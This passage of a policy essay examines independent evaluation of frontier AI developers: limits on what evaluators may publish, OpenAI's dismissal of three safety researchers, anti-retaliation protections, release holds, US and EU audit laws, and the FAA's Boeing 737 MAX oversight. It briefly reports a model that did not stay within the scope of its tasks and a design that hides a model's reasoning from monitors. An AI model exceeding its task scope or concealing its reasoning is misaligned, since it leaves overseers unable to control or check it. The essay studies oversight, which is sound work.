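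Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, their conclusions and what they published. But for firms new to the work, Anthropic reserved the right to comment on and approve reports.

OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

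Both replies leave the developers considerable power. Anthropic's right to approve reports lets it block them, and it applies that right only to the firms with the least experience of standing up to a developer. Anthropic has not said publicly whether Faculty, its first embedded evaluator, is one of those firms. OpenAI's position depends on what counts as confidential. Reuters saw one existing contract that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

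Developers can give up more control than this. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR publish its 2026 study of their agents without their approval, even though METR had used private information. METR still removed some supporting context and did not mark every omission.

The later agreements are clearer about what evaluators can access than about what they can publish. In October, Anthropic announced that METR's staff would get "employee-like access" to its offices, tools and systems. According to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, Anthropic's own staff are expected to share information with METR, except in categories such as model architectures (the internal designs of its models). The same month, METR said OpenAI had redacted some of what METR could share about the test of OpenAI's monitoring.

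OpenAI's November agreements give evaluators access to some source code, training data and unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI says public reporting is a purpose of the programme, but no published rule on who controls the final text covers all four agreements.

Charnock and colleagues would give developers only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redactions affected the conclusions. Amodei has proposed a similar rule, under which Anthropic could remove material that was commercially sensitive, legally privileged, risky for security, or confidential to someone else, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable.

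"Commercially sensitive" is the hardest category to limit. A model's architecture is a valuable secret, but it can also determine whether anyone can read the model's reasoning and catch it misbehaving. An evaluator whose main objection concerned the architecture might be unable to explain that objection in public. The agreement should at least let the evaluator say publicly that it has an unresolved objection, how serious the objection is, and which oversight body has the full version.

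Some agreements might also include an exit clause, which would let the developer block the findings as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. Such a clause could persuade a nervous developer to take part, but the developer would be most likely to use it when the findings were worst.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees to tell them what is happening inside the company. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, on 1 October 2026. Balesni and Korbak had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research.

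CNBC reported that both men said publicly that they believed OpenAI had dismissed them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had given him this reason only orally and without details, and that talking to METR had been his job. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports Balesni's claim that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property. He denies leaking anything.

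Wang said OpenAI had dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work, had asked the company to remove it nearly a year before, and had reported herself after opening a sensitive message by mistake. An OpenAI spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the access itself was not the problem.

OpenAI says all three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. It denies dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns.

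The dismissals followed a leak inquiry. On 1 September The Information had reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. According to The Wall Street Journal, OpenAI suspected the three of passing secrets about its model designs to an outside researcher. Balesni says the investigators named Ryan Greenblatt, who had worked on METR's investigation.

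OpenAI's security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set Signal messages to him to disappear. OpenAI said it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source.

Outsiders can't tell whose account is right. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that OpenAI has referred to a "pattern of misconduct", but the company has not published the details. OpenAI had a legitimate interest in finding out who had leaked the design of its best model. But it could have given each researcher a private written explanation without making any secret public, and the three say they never received one.

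Balesni had already raised a proposal informally with a board member and a senior executive in August. He wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose written reasoning people couldn't see. They listened, but an informal conversation does not oblige anyone to make a decision.

After their dismissal, the three wrote to the Safety and Security Committee, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). They urged OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators and to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with their recommendations. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said this whether or not it meant it, so he regards clear rules for employees as an early test.

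The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR, but METR was one of the four evaluators OpenAI announced in November. Their other fear, that colleagues would stop talking to evaluators, is harder to check. Balesni said former colleagues worried that the company would search their phones. He is not a neutral source, but the worry is understandable, because an employee who doesn't know what Korbak did wrong can't be sure of avoiding it.

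### Protection from retaliation

An employee who might lose their job for escalating an objection doesn't have much of a right to escalate. The evaluators' public letter on minimum conditions, which had more than 200 signatories by October, calls for protection from retaliation. For employees, that protection would need at least:

- **Clear rules on outside contact.** Employees should know whom they may talk to, about what, and through which channel. A secure channel that keeps records would protect the company's secrets and also help an employee rebut a false accusation.
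- **Written reasons.** Before disciplining a reviewer, the company should state what it thinks the reviewer did and let them answer.
- **An independent decision.** If a reviewer has an open objection, a board committee should approve any dismissal, so that the managers under criticism don't decide alone.
- **Cover for honest mistakes.** Few people would object if they had protection only when they turned out to be right.

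These protections should not give anyone immunity for leaking. Otherwise, an employee could gain immunity by filing an objection as soon as a leak inquiry began. The committee would have to examine the evidence and allow the dismissal if it showed serious misconduct.

Such a check might have made an earlier dispute at OpenAI less bitter. The company dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that he was really fired for taking security concerns to the board, the most senior internal route for raising them.

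Outside evaluators face different threats. Charnock and colleagues recommend a *safe harbor*, a promise that the developer will not take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. They also want evaluators to be able to report serious risks to the authorities without retaliation from the developer or their own employer. An evaluation company with a large contract could have as strong an incentive as the developer to keep its staff quiet.

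A safe harbor would not stop a developer from quietly declining to renew an evaluator's access. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence PBC, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A developer could reduce the fear of losing access by requiring its board committee, which would know about any open objections, to approve any decision not to renew.

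CNBC's *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry* quotes a 2024 open letter in which current and former OpenAI employees argued that special corporate governance structures could not overcome AI companies' financial incentives to avoid oversight. If they are right, reviewers need a protected way to escalate findings outside the company as well as inside it.

### Should a reviewer be able to stop a release?

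Many managers would say that reviewers should advise and the people accountable for the company should decide. A chief executive can weigh the risk of releasing a model against the drawbacks of waiting, while a reviewer may know about only one finding. Reviewers are also more likely to be blamed for a disaster than for a delay, so they may block too many releases. And if a release needs the reviewer's approval, the reviewer becomes partly responsible for it and is no longer an independent check.

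Managers sometimes stop releases themselves. ITPro reported that OpenAI decided not to release the successor to Astra after finding that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. But a right to escalate matters most when managers don't think there is a problem, and advice can then easily come too late.

Suppose a week's hold costs a developer $20 million, and releasing an unsafe model would cause $2 billion of harm. A hold is worthwhile if it prevents that harm more than 1% of the time. But if the developer would bear only a tenth of the harm and other people the rest, a hold pays for the developer only if it prevents the harm more than 10% of the time. Even a careful manager who considered only the company's interests would therefore allow too few holds.

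The best compromise is probably to let reviewers start a hold but not decide how it ends. It could work like this:

1. The reviewer rates the possible harm as high, names the disputed claim and says what evidence would settle it.
2. The release stops. The developer can still tighten a filter or shut down a model, since a hold shouldn't prevent urgent safety measures.
3. A senior executive who isn't responsible for the release decides within five working days and gives written reasons.
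4. The reviewer can appeal once to the board committee, which has another five working days. The hold stays in place until it decides.

If the executive misses the deadline, the objection should go to the committee automatically. Otherwise an executive could avoid signing anything, and the hold would last indefinitely.

As at NASA, the accountable people would still make the decision, and the reviewer would control only what happens until they do. For the looser Arabic filter, someone would have to sign a statement accepting a 6% miss rate when the company's limit was 3%.

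An outside evaluator could have the same power to start a hold during an assessment, or could ask the head of validation to start one. The developer would probably prefer the second arrangement, but the evaluator should then be able to appeal to the board committee if the head of validation refuses.

Reviewers could misuse holds, so internal auditors should examine every hold and its outcome. If executives lift nearly all holds, the reviewers may be too cautious or the executives may be unwilling to listen. The auditors would need the written reasons to tell which.

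## What the law requires of frontier developers

No US or EU rule on frontier AI lets an outside reviewer pause a release, so reviewers have this power only if the developer voluntarily grants it. Where the rules call for outside review, reviewers mostly check whether the developer followed its own procedures.

| Rule | Is outside review compulsory? | What the reviewer checks | Route for an unresolved objection | Fairness | Start |
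|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, every year | Compliance with the law and the developer's own framework | None for the auditor | No | 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | No | A model's risks, if a developer asks | None | Possibly | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | No, but auditors must register | Controls needed to comply with state law | None | Possibly | 1 January 2029 |
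| New York's RAISE Act | No | Nothing | None | No | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | For developers that sign the Code, with exceptions | Whether a model poses a systemic risk | None guaranteed | Only in severe cases | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| White House accord | Promised but unenforceable | Whether controls operate as intended | Reports go to a board committee | No | Signed 29 September 2026 |

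### Following a framework and being right

A compliance audit checks whether a developer did what the law or its own framework required, not whether its findings are true. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that testers will send each new model 300 requests for help with chemical weapons, and that it will release the model only if the model refuses them all. An auditor would pass the developer after confirming that the testers sent 300 requests, the model refused every one and the right executive approved the release.

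A validator would point out that 300 clean tests can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 1%, and then try attacks the testers left out. The two reviews can also disagree in the other direction, since a developer that skipped a promised test would fail the audit even if its model was harmless.

### What Illinois requires

Illinois was the first US state to require annual outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires them of companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and whose group revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

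The developer chooses and pays its auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat chose and paid theirs. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. But the Act doesn't define "financial interest" or mention other business between the two. Accenture, which profits when businesses adopt Anthropic's models, might therefore be allowed to audit Anthropic.

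Auditors get all the materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require auditors to read these on its premises and can restrict note-taking. The Act does not mention staff interviews or a right to run tests on the model, though an auditor could argue that both are necessary. A validator couldn't do the job without them.

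The auditor's report states whether the developer substantially complied, and describes any material deviations and the state of the developer's internal controls. It also discloses the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest. Within 30 days the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material but must explain the redactions. Officials have a right only to the redacted report, although the wording of another provision implies that they may hold the full one.

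An auditor can recommend better compliance procedures, but the developer doesn't have to respond to the recommendation, and the Act sets no penalty for ignoring it. A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

Employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents have stronger rights than the auditor. They can report a specific and substantial danger to state or federal officials, or to managers with authority over them, and the developer may not retaliate. A large developer must also give them a way to report anonymously within the company and receive monthly updates on its response. It must share these reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly, but not with anyone a report accuses.

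An in-house safety validator would probably qualify, and could then get a concern to the directors. But the concern could take three months to reach them, and the model might be released before then. The protected recipients also don't include outside evaluators, so this part of the Act would not protect an employee for talking to METR.

### Could the Illinois audit test a finding?

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the audit as a move from developers' own reports to independent verification. Section 10 of the Act calls for an audit "of compliance with the requirements of this Section". Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) also describes an audit of compliance, with an assessment of the internal controls that support it.

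Most of Section 10 concerns procedure. A developer must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risks and uses third parties. But Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who checks compliance with the whole Section would therefore have to consider whether the developer's published findings are true, which seems much closer to validation.

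The next paragraph of the Act greatly narrows the ban by exempting statements that the developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

| Published safety finding | Does it break the Illinois ban? | Would a validator object? |
|---|---|---|
| True and well supported | No | No |
| True but poorly supported | Probably not | Yes |
| False, but honest and reasonable | No | Yes |
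| Materially false, and dishonest or unreasonable | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's report on automated research is an example of the poorly supported case, since METR agreed with its conclusion but did not agree that the evidence was adequate. A developer could make an honest and reasonable mistake if its filter had a gap that nobody there had noticed. Finding such gaps is one of the main reasons to have validators.

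The word "reasonable" gives a conscientious auditor some discretion, because judging whether a claim was reasonable means looking at the evidence. An auditor might object, for example, if a developer had reworded 30 requests ten times each and called them 300 independent tests. But the Act doesn't require the auditor to rerun those tests or try new ones.

Another section of the Illinois law supports a broader reading. Illinois will accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks" that are at least substantially equivalent to the Illinois audits. The legislators may therefore have expected auditors to examine the assessments themselves. But the audit duty refers only to compliance, and a firm worried about being sued will probably read it narrowly.

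The audit is also annual, while the developer must publish its risk assessments by the day it releases a model. In February, an auditor could find a serious mistake in the assessment of a model that customers have used since the previous spring.

The Act could still help a validation function indirectly. If a developer wrote the function into its framework, with deadlines and a right to start a hold, it would have to keep those promises or risk a fine, and the auditor would check whether it had. But the same fine gives the company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague. The developer can also weaken a promise later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

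### California regulates the auditors

California's governor signed two bills on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a state designation for expert auditors, and AB 1405 sets rules for people who audit compliance, but neither requires a developer to hire an auditor.

SB 813 gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems (final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026). These auditors can charge market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. When setting the criteria, the agency must consider whether an auditor reaches its conclusions free from the developer's control and has no "operational or management dependence" on the developer.

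The agency may find operational dependence hard to define. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied for free. METR took no fee, but it could hardly have done the analysis without those credits or a large budget of its own.

SB 813 does not give verification organisations a right to access a developer or to object to a finding. They must report to the state each year on their methods and on changes to their governance and funding, but they need not report their findings about any model.

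CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which compares successive versions of the bill, shows that a more ambitious early draft defined an audit as a check on whether a model met minimum requirements for "safety, efficacy, reliability, or security" under state law. The final definition covers only the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs for compliance, not the model itself.

A developer could still hire a verification organisation to check a safety finding, since these organisations must be good at assessing risk, but it would get little legal benefit. *SB 813*, an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, describes an early version of the bill that would have shielded developers from claims for injury or property damage if a private body had certified the model. The bill's sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of those bodies. Under the final law, an audit that follows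 the state's standards is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide the case. This seems fairer to anyone injured by a certified model, although it removes the main reason for a developer to volunteer for an audit.

AB 1405 has the more detailed rules on independence. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors will be able to conduct covered audits from 1 January 2029. They can't take on an audit if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair their independence, which is a wider test than Illinois's. They also can't audit their own work, or assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit at the developer in the previous 12 months.

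Auditors can't seek a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier draft would also have stopped them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards, but the legislature dropped that rule, so an auditor can apply the day after finishing. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's standards instead.

The auditor gives the report to the developer, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law protects an auditor's employees who report their own firm's misconduct to officials, one of the protections Charnock and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't help an auditor whose objection the developer has ignored.

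These rules, California's strictest on independence, apply to audits of the controls a developer needs to comply with state law. Someone who tests only whether a model can help make a weapon probably wouldn't have to register, so the rules may not cover many validators.

### New York's disclosure law

New York's RAISE Act does not require outside review, so it sets no independence test for auditors and gives them no access or right to object. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) treats the amended New York law, California's SB 53 and the Illinois Act as versions of one template, and lists the audit as one of Illinois's main additions.

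The shared template mostly requires disclosure. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) lists published frameworks, risk assessments, transparency reports and incident reporting among its parts. A validator can check these disclosures, but a developer can comply without using a validator.

### Europe comes closest to validation

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of these models must evaluate them and reduce the risks. The Act doesn't require them to use an outside evaluator, but the Code of Practice of July 2025, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, goes further than the Act.

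Under Commitment 8 of the Code, which covers responsibility inside the company, a signatory assigns someone, such as a head of internal audit, to provide assurance to the board's supervisory side or another independent body. That person assesses whether the company's ways of assessing and reducing risk are adequate, not only whether staff followed them. The Code also treats open challenge to risk decisions as a sign of a healthy company culture. This encourages challenge but does not guarantee a hearing, a written decision or a hold to a reviewer whom managers ignore.

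Appendix 3.5 requires signatories to have both their own staff and qualified, independent outsiders evaluate the model. The outside evaluators produce their own evidence about whether the model is dangerous, so their work is much closer to validation than the Illinois audit. Under the Code, they are to receive adequate access, information and time. The developer must give the EU's AI Office any available outside reports, subject to confidentiality, or explain why it used no outside evaluator.

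A developer can do without outside evaluators in two cases. Either its model is similarly safe to one that has already been through the process, or it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified. The second exception is understandable while evaluators are scarce, but it depends heavily on what "qualified" and "independent" mean, and the AI Office was still asking experts about both in June 2026.

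The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, without relying on the developer's goodwill. A scientific panel can warn the AI Office about a systemic risk. The Next Web reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, probably to this panel. However, the Code doesn't give an evaluator hired by a developer the right to make the Commission act.

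### The White House accord and the federal bill

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page accord on AI safety. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its main terms. Each company promises to:

1. monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and stop them from hacking other systems;
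2. empower an internal team to ensure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
3. have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
4. designate an independent board committee to receive reports from all of these people and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The structure resembles the three lines model, with outside reviewers added. The fourth promise is the most useful for escalation because outside reviewers' reports are supposed to reach directors who can overrule the head of research. But the accord doesn't define independence, guarantee access, require publication or specify what happens to a release while an objection is unresolved.

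The outside reviewer assesses whether controls are "operating as intended". That could include attacking a filter to see whether it works, not just reading the company's procedures. It might not include judging whether the company's own standard is adequate. For example, a filter designed to miss up to 10% of chemical weapons requests would be operating as intended if it missed 9%.

Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump called it "morally binding". Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves". Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that there is no government-appointed auditor or common testing method,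 and that the companies will develop the standards among themselves.

In June, Trump signed an executive order that asked developers for early government access to advanced models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that the order asks for a month of early access, down from 90 days in a draft. Government testers could use that month to check a developer's findings before release, which an annual auditor usually can't do. But outsiders couldn't tell how the reviews would work. In Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), advocacy groups asked the White House on 9 September to publish the framework behind the reviews.

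The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would make outside review compulsory nationwide. It was introduced on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to determine that a developer's safety protocols are rigorous enough to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. This goes further than Illinois, because a developer could follow a weak protocol perfectly and still fail. But the review would concern protocols, and a rigorous protocol can still produce a wrong finding about a particular model.

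The bill might also replace the Illinois audits before they begin. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that Representative Lori Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal law. The bill was then with the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December.

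### Half of a joint function

These rules mostly leave fairness out. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. A model that wrongly rejected 100,000 job applicants would not meet this definition.

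Suppose a developer publishes the claim that its chemistry filter "works equally well in every supported language", but the filter misses three times as many harmful requests in Arabic as in English. The claim may then be a false statement about how the developer manages catastrophic risk, and the Illinois auditor should examine it. The claim would be just as false if the filter instead blocked three times as many harmless questions in Arabic as in English, but the auditor would have no reason to examine it.

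California's new laws are broader. AB 1405 covers audits of controls needed to comply with any state law, which could include a law against discrimination, and SB 813 doesn't limit the risks that verification organisations can assess. But developers don't have to commission either kind of audit.

The EU Code requires every signatory to assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other large-scale risks, including risks to fundamental rights. Discrimination could qualify if it was severe and widespread enough, but a modest gap between groups in wrongful blocks almost certainly wouldn't. The rules that deal directly with discrimination, such as New York City's and Colorado's, apply to particular uses like hiring.

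A developer with a joint validation function would therefore face compulsory audits and fines for its safety work and very little for its fairness work. Managers will probably spend money on the work that carries fines, as Black and colleagues' interviews at banks suggest. Adding fairness to the published safety framework may not help, because Illinois defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risk. The board itself would have to protect the fairness team, for example by having internal auditors examine both the safety and fairness work every year.

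### Should audits be compulsory?

Supporters of compulsory audits argue that developers won't take strong enough measures otherwise. Joseph Miller, founder of PauseAI UK, which wants to slow AI development, told CBS News that government needs to lead because companies probably won't act without it. Illinois state senator Mary Edly-Allen argues in the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen’s landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks* for putting safeguards in place before a preventable catastrophe occurs. OpenAI also supports compulsory federal audits, though it has not endorsed the whole FRONTIER Act. Large developers may find one national audit cheaper than several state ones.

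Supporters of a voluntary approach want to increase the supply of auditors first. ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* presents SB 813's qualifications and standards as a foundation for a field of independent evaluators. The concern about supply is sensible, since requiring an audit in 2028 can't produce people who know how to do one. But under a voluntary approach, the developers most in need of review are probably the least likely to volunteer.

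At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because AI auditing lacks objective standards, according to Citizen Portal's summary. She warned that a registry of auditors without clear standards would lead to questionable audits and "breed distrust". Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition, which supported the bill, said that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements" and that registered auditors could give the public similar confidence in AI.

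The Chamber represents businesses that would have to pay for audits, but New York City's experience supports its argument. Some vendors there presented bias audits as proof of fairness even though missing data left the results very uncertain. An Illinois developer could advertise that it had passed an independent safety audit, and most customers would assume that somebody had tested whether the model was safe.

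The Illinois audits still seem worth having, because a developer that knows someone will check is less likely to skip its own tests. The risk of false assurance comes mainly from how companies describe the results. AB 1405 requires auditors to list matters they did not assess, but only those within the audit's scope, so an auditor hired to check procedures would not have to mention that nobody had retested the findings. Legislators could easily fix this by requiring every published report to name the safety and fairness findings the auditor tested, or to state that the auditor tested none.

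## How other regulated sectors arrange independent review

Even if every audit report named the findings the auditor had tested, readers would still want to know who chose the auditor and who would notice careless work. Regulators of aircraft, nuclear plants, banks, medicine and company accounts have worked on these questions for decades and changed many of their rules only after a disaster. The table compares their arrangements with those for frontier AI.

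| Sector and reviewer | Who appoints the reviewer | Who pays | Guaranteed access | Who can impose a hold | Where disputes go | Who checks the reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft design: manufacturer's own staff, acting for the regulator | Manufacturer, with the regulator's approval | Manufacturer | An employee's access | The regulator; staff can also withhold approval | A unit inside the company, then the regulator | The regulator |
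| US nuclear plants: resident inspectors | The regulator | Plants, through fees to the regulator | Equal to a plant employee's, by law | The regulator | The regulator, then the courts | An inspector general and Congress |
| Large US banks: on-site examiners | Bank supervisors | Mostly banks, through levies | All the bank's affairs, by law | Supervisors, through formal orders | Appeals within the agency | Inspectors general and Congress |
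| Drug trials: data monitoring committee | The trial's sponsor | Sponsor | Results for each treatment group | Sponsor, on the committee's advice; also regulators and ethics boards | The sponsor, sometimes a regulator | Nobody routinely |
| EU medical devices: notified bodies | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Files, factories and samples | The notified body, by suspending its certificate; also national authorities | The notified body's appeals process, then the courts | National authorities, with EU experts |
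| US listed companies' accounts: outside auditors | The board's audit committee | Company | The records and staff needed for the audit | The auditor can refuse to sign | The audit committee, and in some cases the SEC | A public oversight board |
| Frontier AI: outside evaluators | Usually the developer | Developer, evaluator or donors | Whatever the contract allows | The developer; in the EU, also the Commission | Sometimes a board committee | No official body yet |

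Like AI developers, aircraft makers, drug companies, device makers and listed companies choose their own reviewers. But most of the other sectors also have legal rights of access, a regulator that can stop the activity, and someone who checks the reviewers. Failures in the oversight of aircraft, implants and banks suggest that these safeguards aren't always enough.

### Aircraft makers that approve their own designs

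The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to certify that a new aircraft design is safe before airlines can fly it. It has too few engineers to check everything itself, so it lets some manufacturers do much of the approval work under an arrangement called *organization designation authorization* (ODA). The manufacturer selects employees for an ODA unit, and they decide on the FAA's behalf whether parts of the design meet FAA rules. Boeing has had this authority since 2009.

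The unit members know the aircraft well and can see nearly everything, but they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and careers. An in-house validation team has the same advantages and depends on its employer in the same way.

The arrangement failed with the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had flight control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time, and in both crashes a faulty sensor triggered it repeatedly.

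By 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, including the plans that contained MCAS, according to Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. Democratic staff of a congressional committee later examined how Boeing's representatives had used this authority. House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes three episodes involving MCAS:

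- In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and called the result "catastrophic". Four of the FAA's representatives at Boeing knew about this evidence. The committee's staff found no sign that any of them told the FAA.
- In 2013 a representative agreed to a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system. Boeing feared that calling it new would raise costs and lead to more certification work and pilot training.
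- In 2016 a representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly, and what would happen if the sensor failed. Boeing did not properly address the concerns, and the representative did not take them to the FAA.

The third episode is the most useful for a frontier developer. A reviewer identified the problem two years before the first crash and raised it with colleagues, but no one reported it outside the company. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, some of the representatives' failures to speak up did not break FAA rules or guidance. Reviewers who have a right to escalate may therefore also need a duty to report some concerns, such as any test result that the testers call catastrophic.

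Pressure may explain some of the silence. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. They also could not depend on the FAA for support, since its managers sometimes overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour, for example over lightning protection on the 787.

The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2021 that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process for certifying the 737 MAX. Yet the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the plane's flight-control software, until after the first crash. An audit that only checked compliance, like the one Illinois requires of AI developers, might well have passed the plane. Aviacionaldia, citing Reuters, reported that the inspector general also found cases in which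 the same engineer had worked on a design and then approved it for the FAA.

The power to impose a hold is of little use if a regulator is willing to wait. The FAA could have grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after the first crash. In December 2018, the agency estimated that, without a fix, the worldwide fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash followed three months after that estimate.

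### What the 2020 reform changed

In the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, Congress removed a requirement in the U.S. Code that the FAA "delegate fully" the tasks listed in a manufacturer's procedures manual. The FAA had been allowed to limit that delegation only if an investigation showed that safety or the public interest required it.

Manufacturers still choose who joins an ODA unit, but the FAA now has to approve each new member who works on aircraft design. Under the U.S. Code, the agency has 30 days to decide, can withdraw its approval at any time, and can't hand the decision back to the manufacturer. A supervisor at a maker of large aircraft who interferes with a unit member's work can face a civil penalty.

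The U.S. Code's *Interference with the duties of organization designation authorization unit members* covers threats, harassment, and giving a unit member other duties that conflict with their work for the FAA. An AI developer would be doing something similar if it asked a validator to help meet a release deadline. One weakness is that members report interference to an office inside the manufacturer, which investigates before it informs the FAA.

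An expert panel required by the Act spent a year examining how well this worked at Boeing, reading more than 4,000 pages of company documents and conducting over 250 interviews. The FAA's *Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review Report*, completed in February 2024, found that Boeing's reorganisation of its ODA unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation. But managers could still punish a unit member through pay or the rankings used to decide who goes on unpaid leave. A supervisor who set a member's pay could also take part in the annual audit of that member's work for the FAA.

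Some unit members reported that they still answered to their old supervisors, despite the new organisation chart. When the panel asked Boeing for figures showing whether its measures to protect the unit worked, Boeing provided none. FAA staff also described cases in which their managers had made agreements with Boeing that overruled both the FAA's oversight team and the unit members, without consulting either group.

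The panel included the manager of the FAA office that oversees Boeing's certification work, so it was not fully independent of the FAA. This connection makes its criticism of FAA managers more convincing, although reviewers with no ties to the agency might have been harsher.

The FAA accepted all 53 of the panel's recommendations in its *Review Panel's Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA)* (2024). A month later, the Department of Transportation's inspector general published *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), which found those processes ineffective. The audit suggests that the FAA had not yet solved its wider problems, but it covered how Boeing builds aircraft, so it doesn't show that the reform of design approvals failed.

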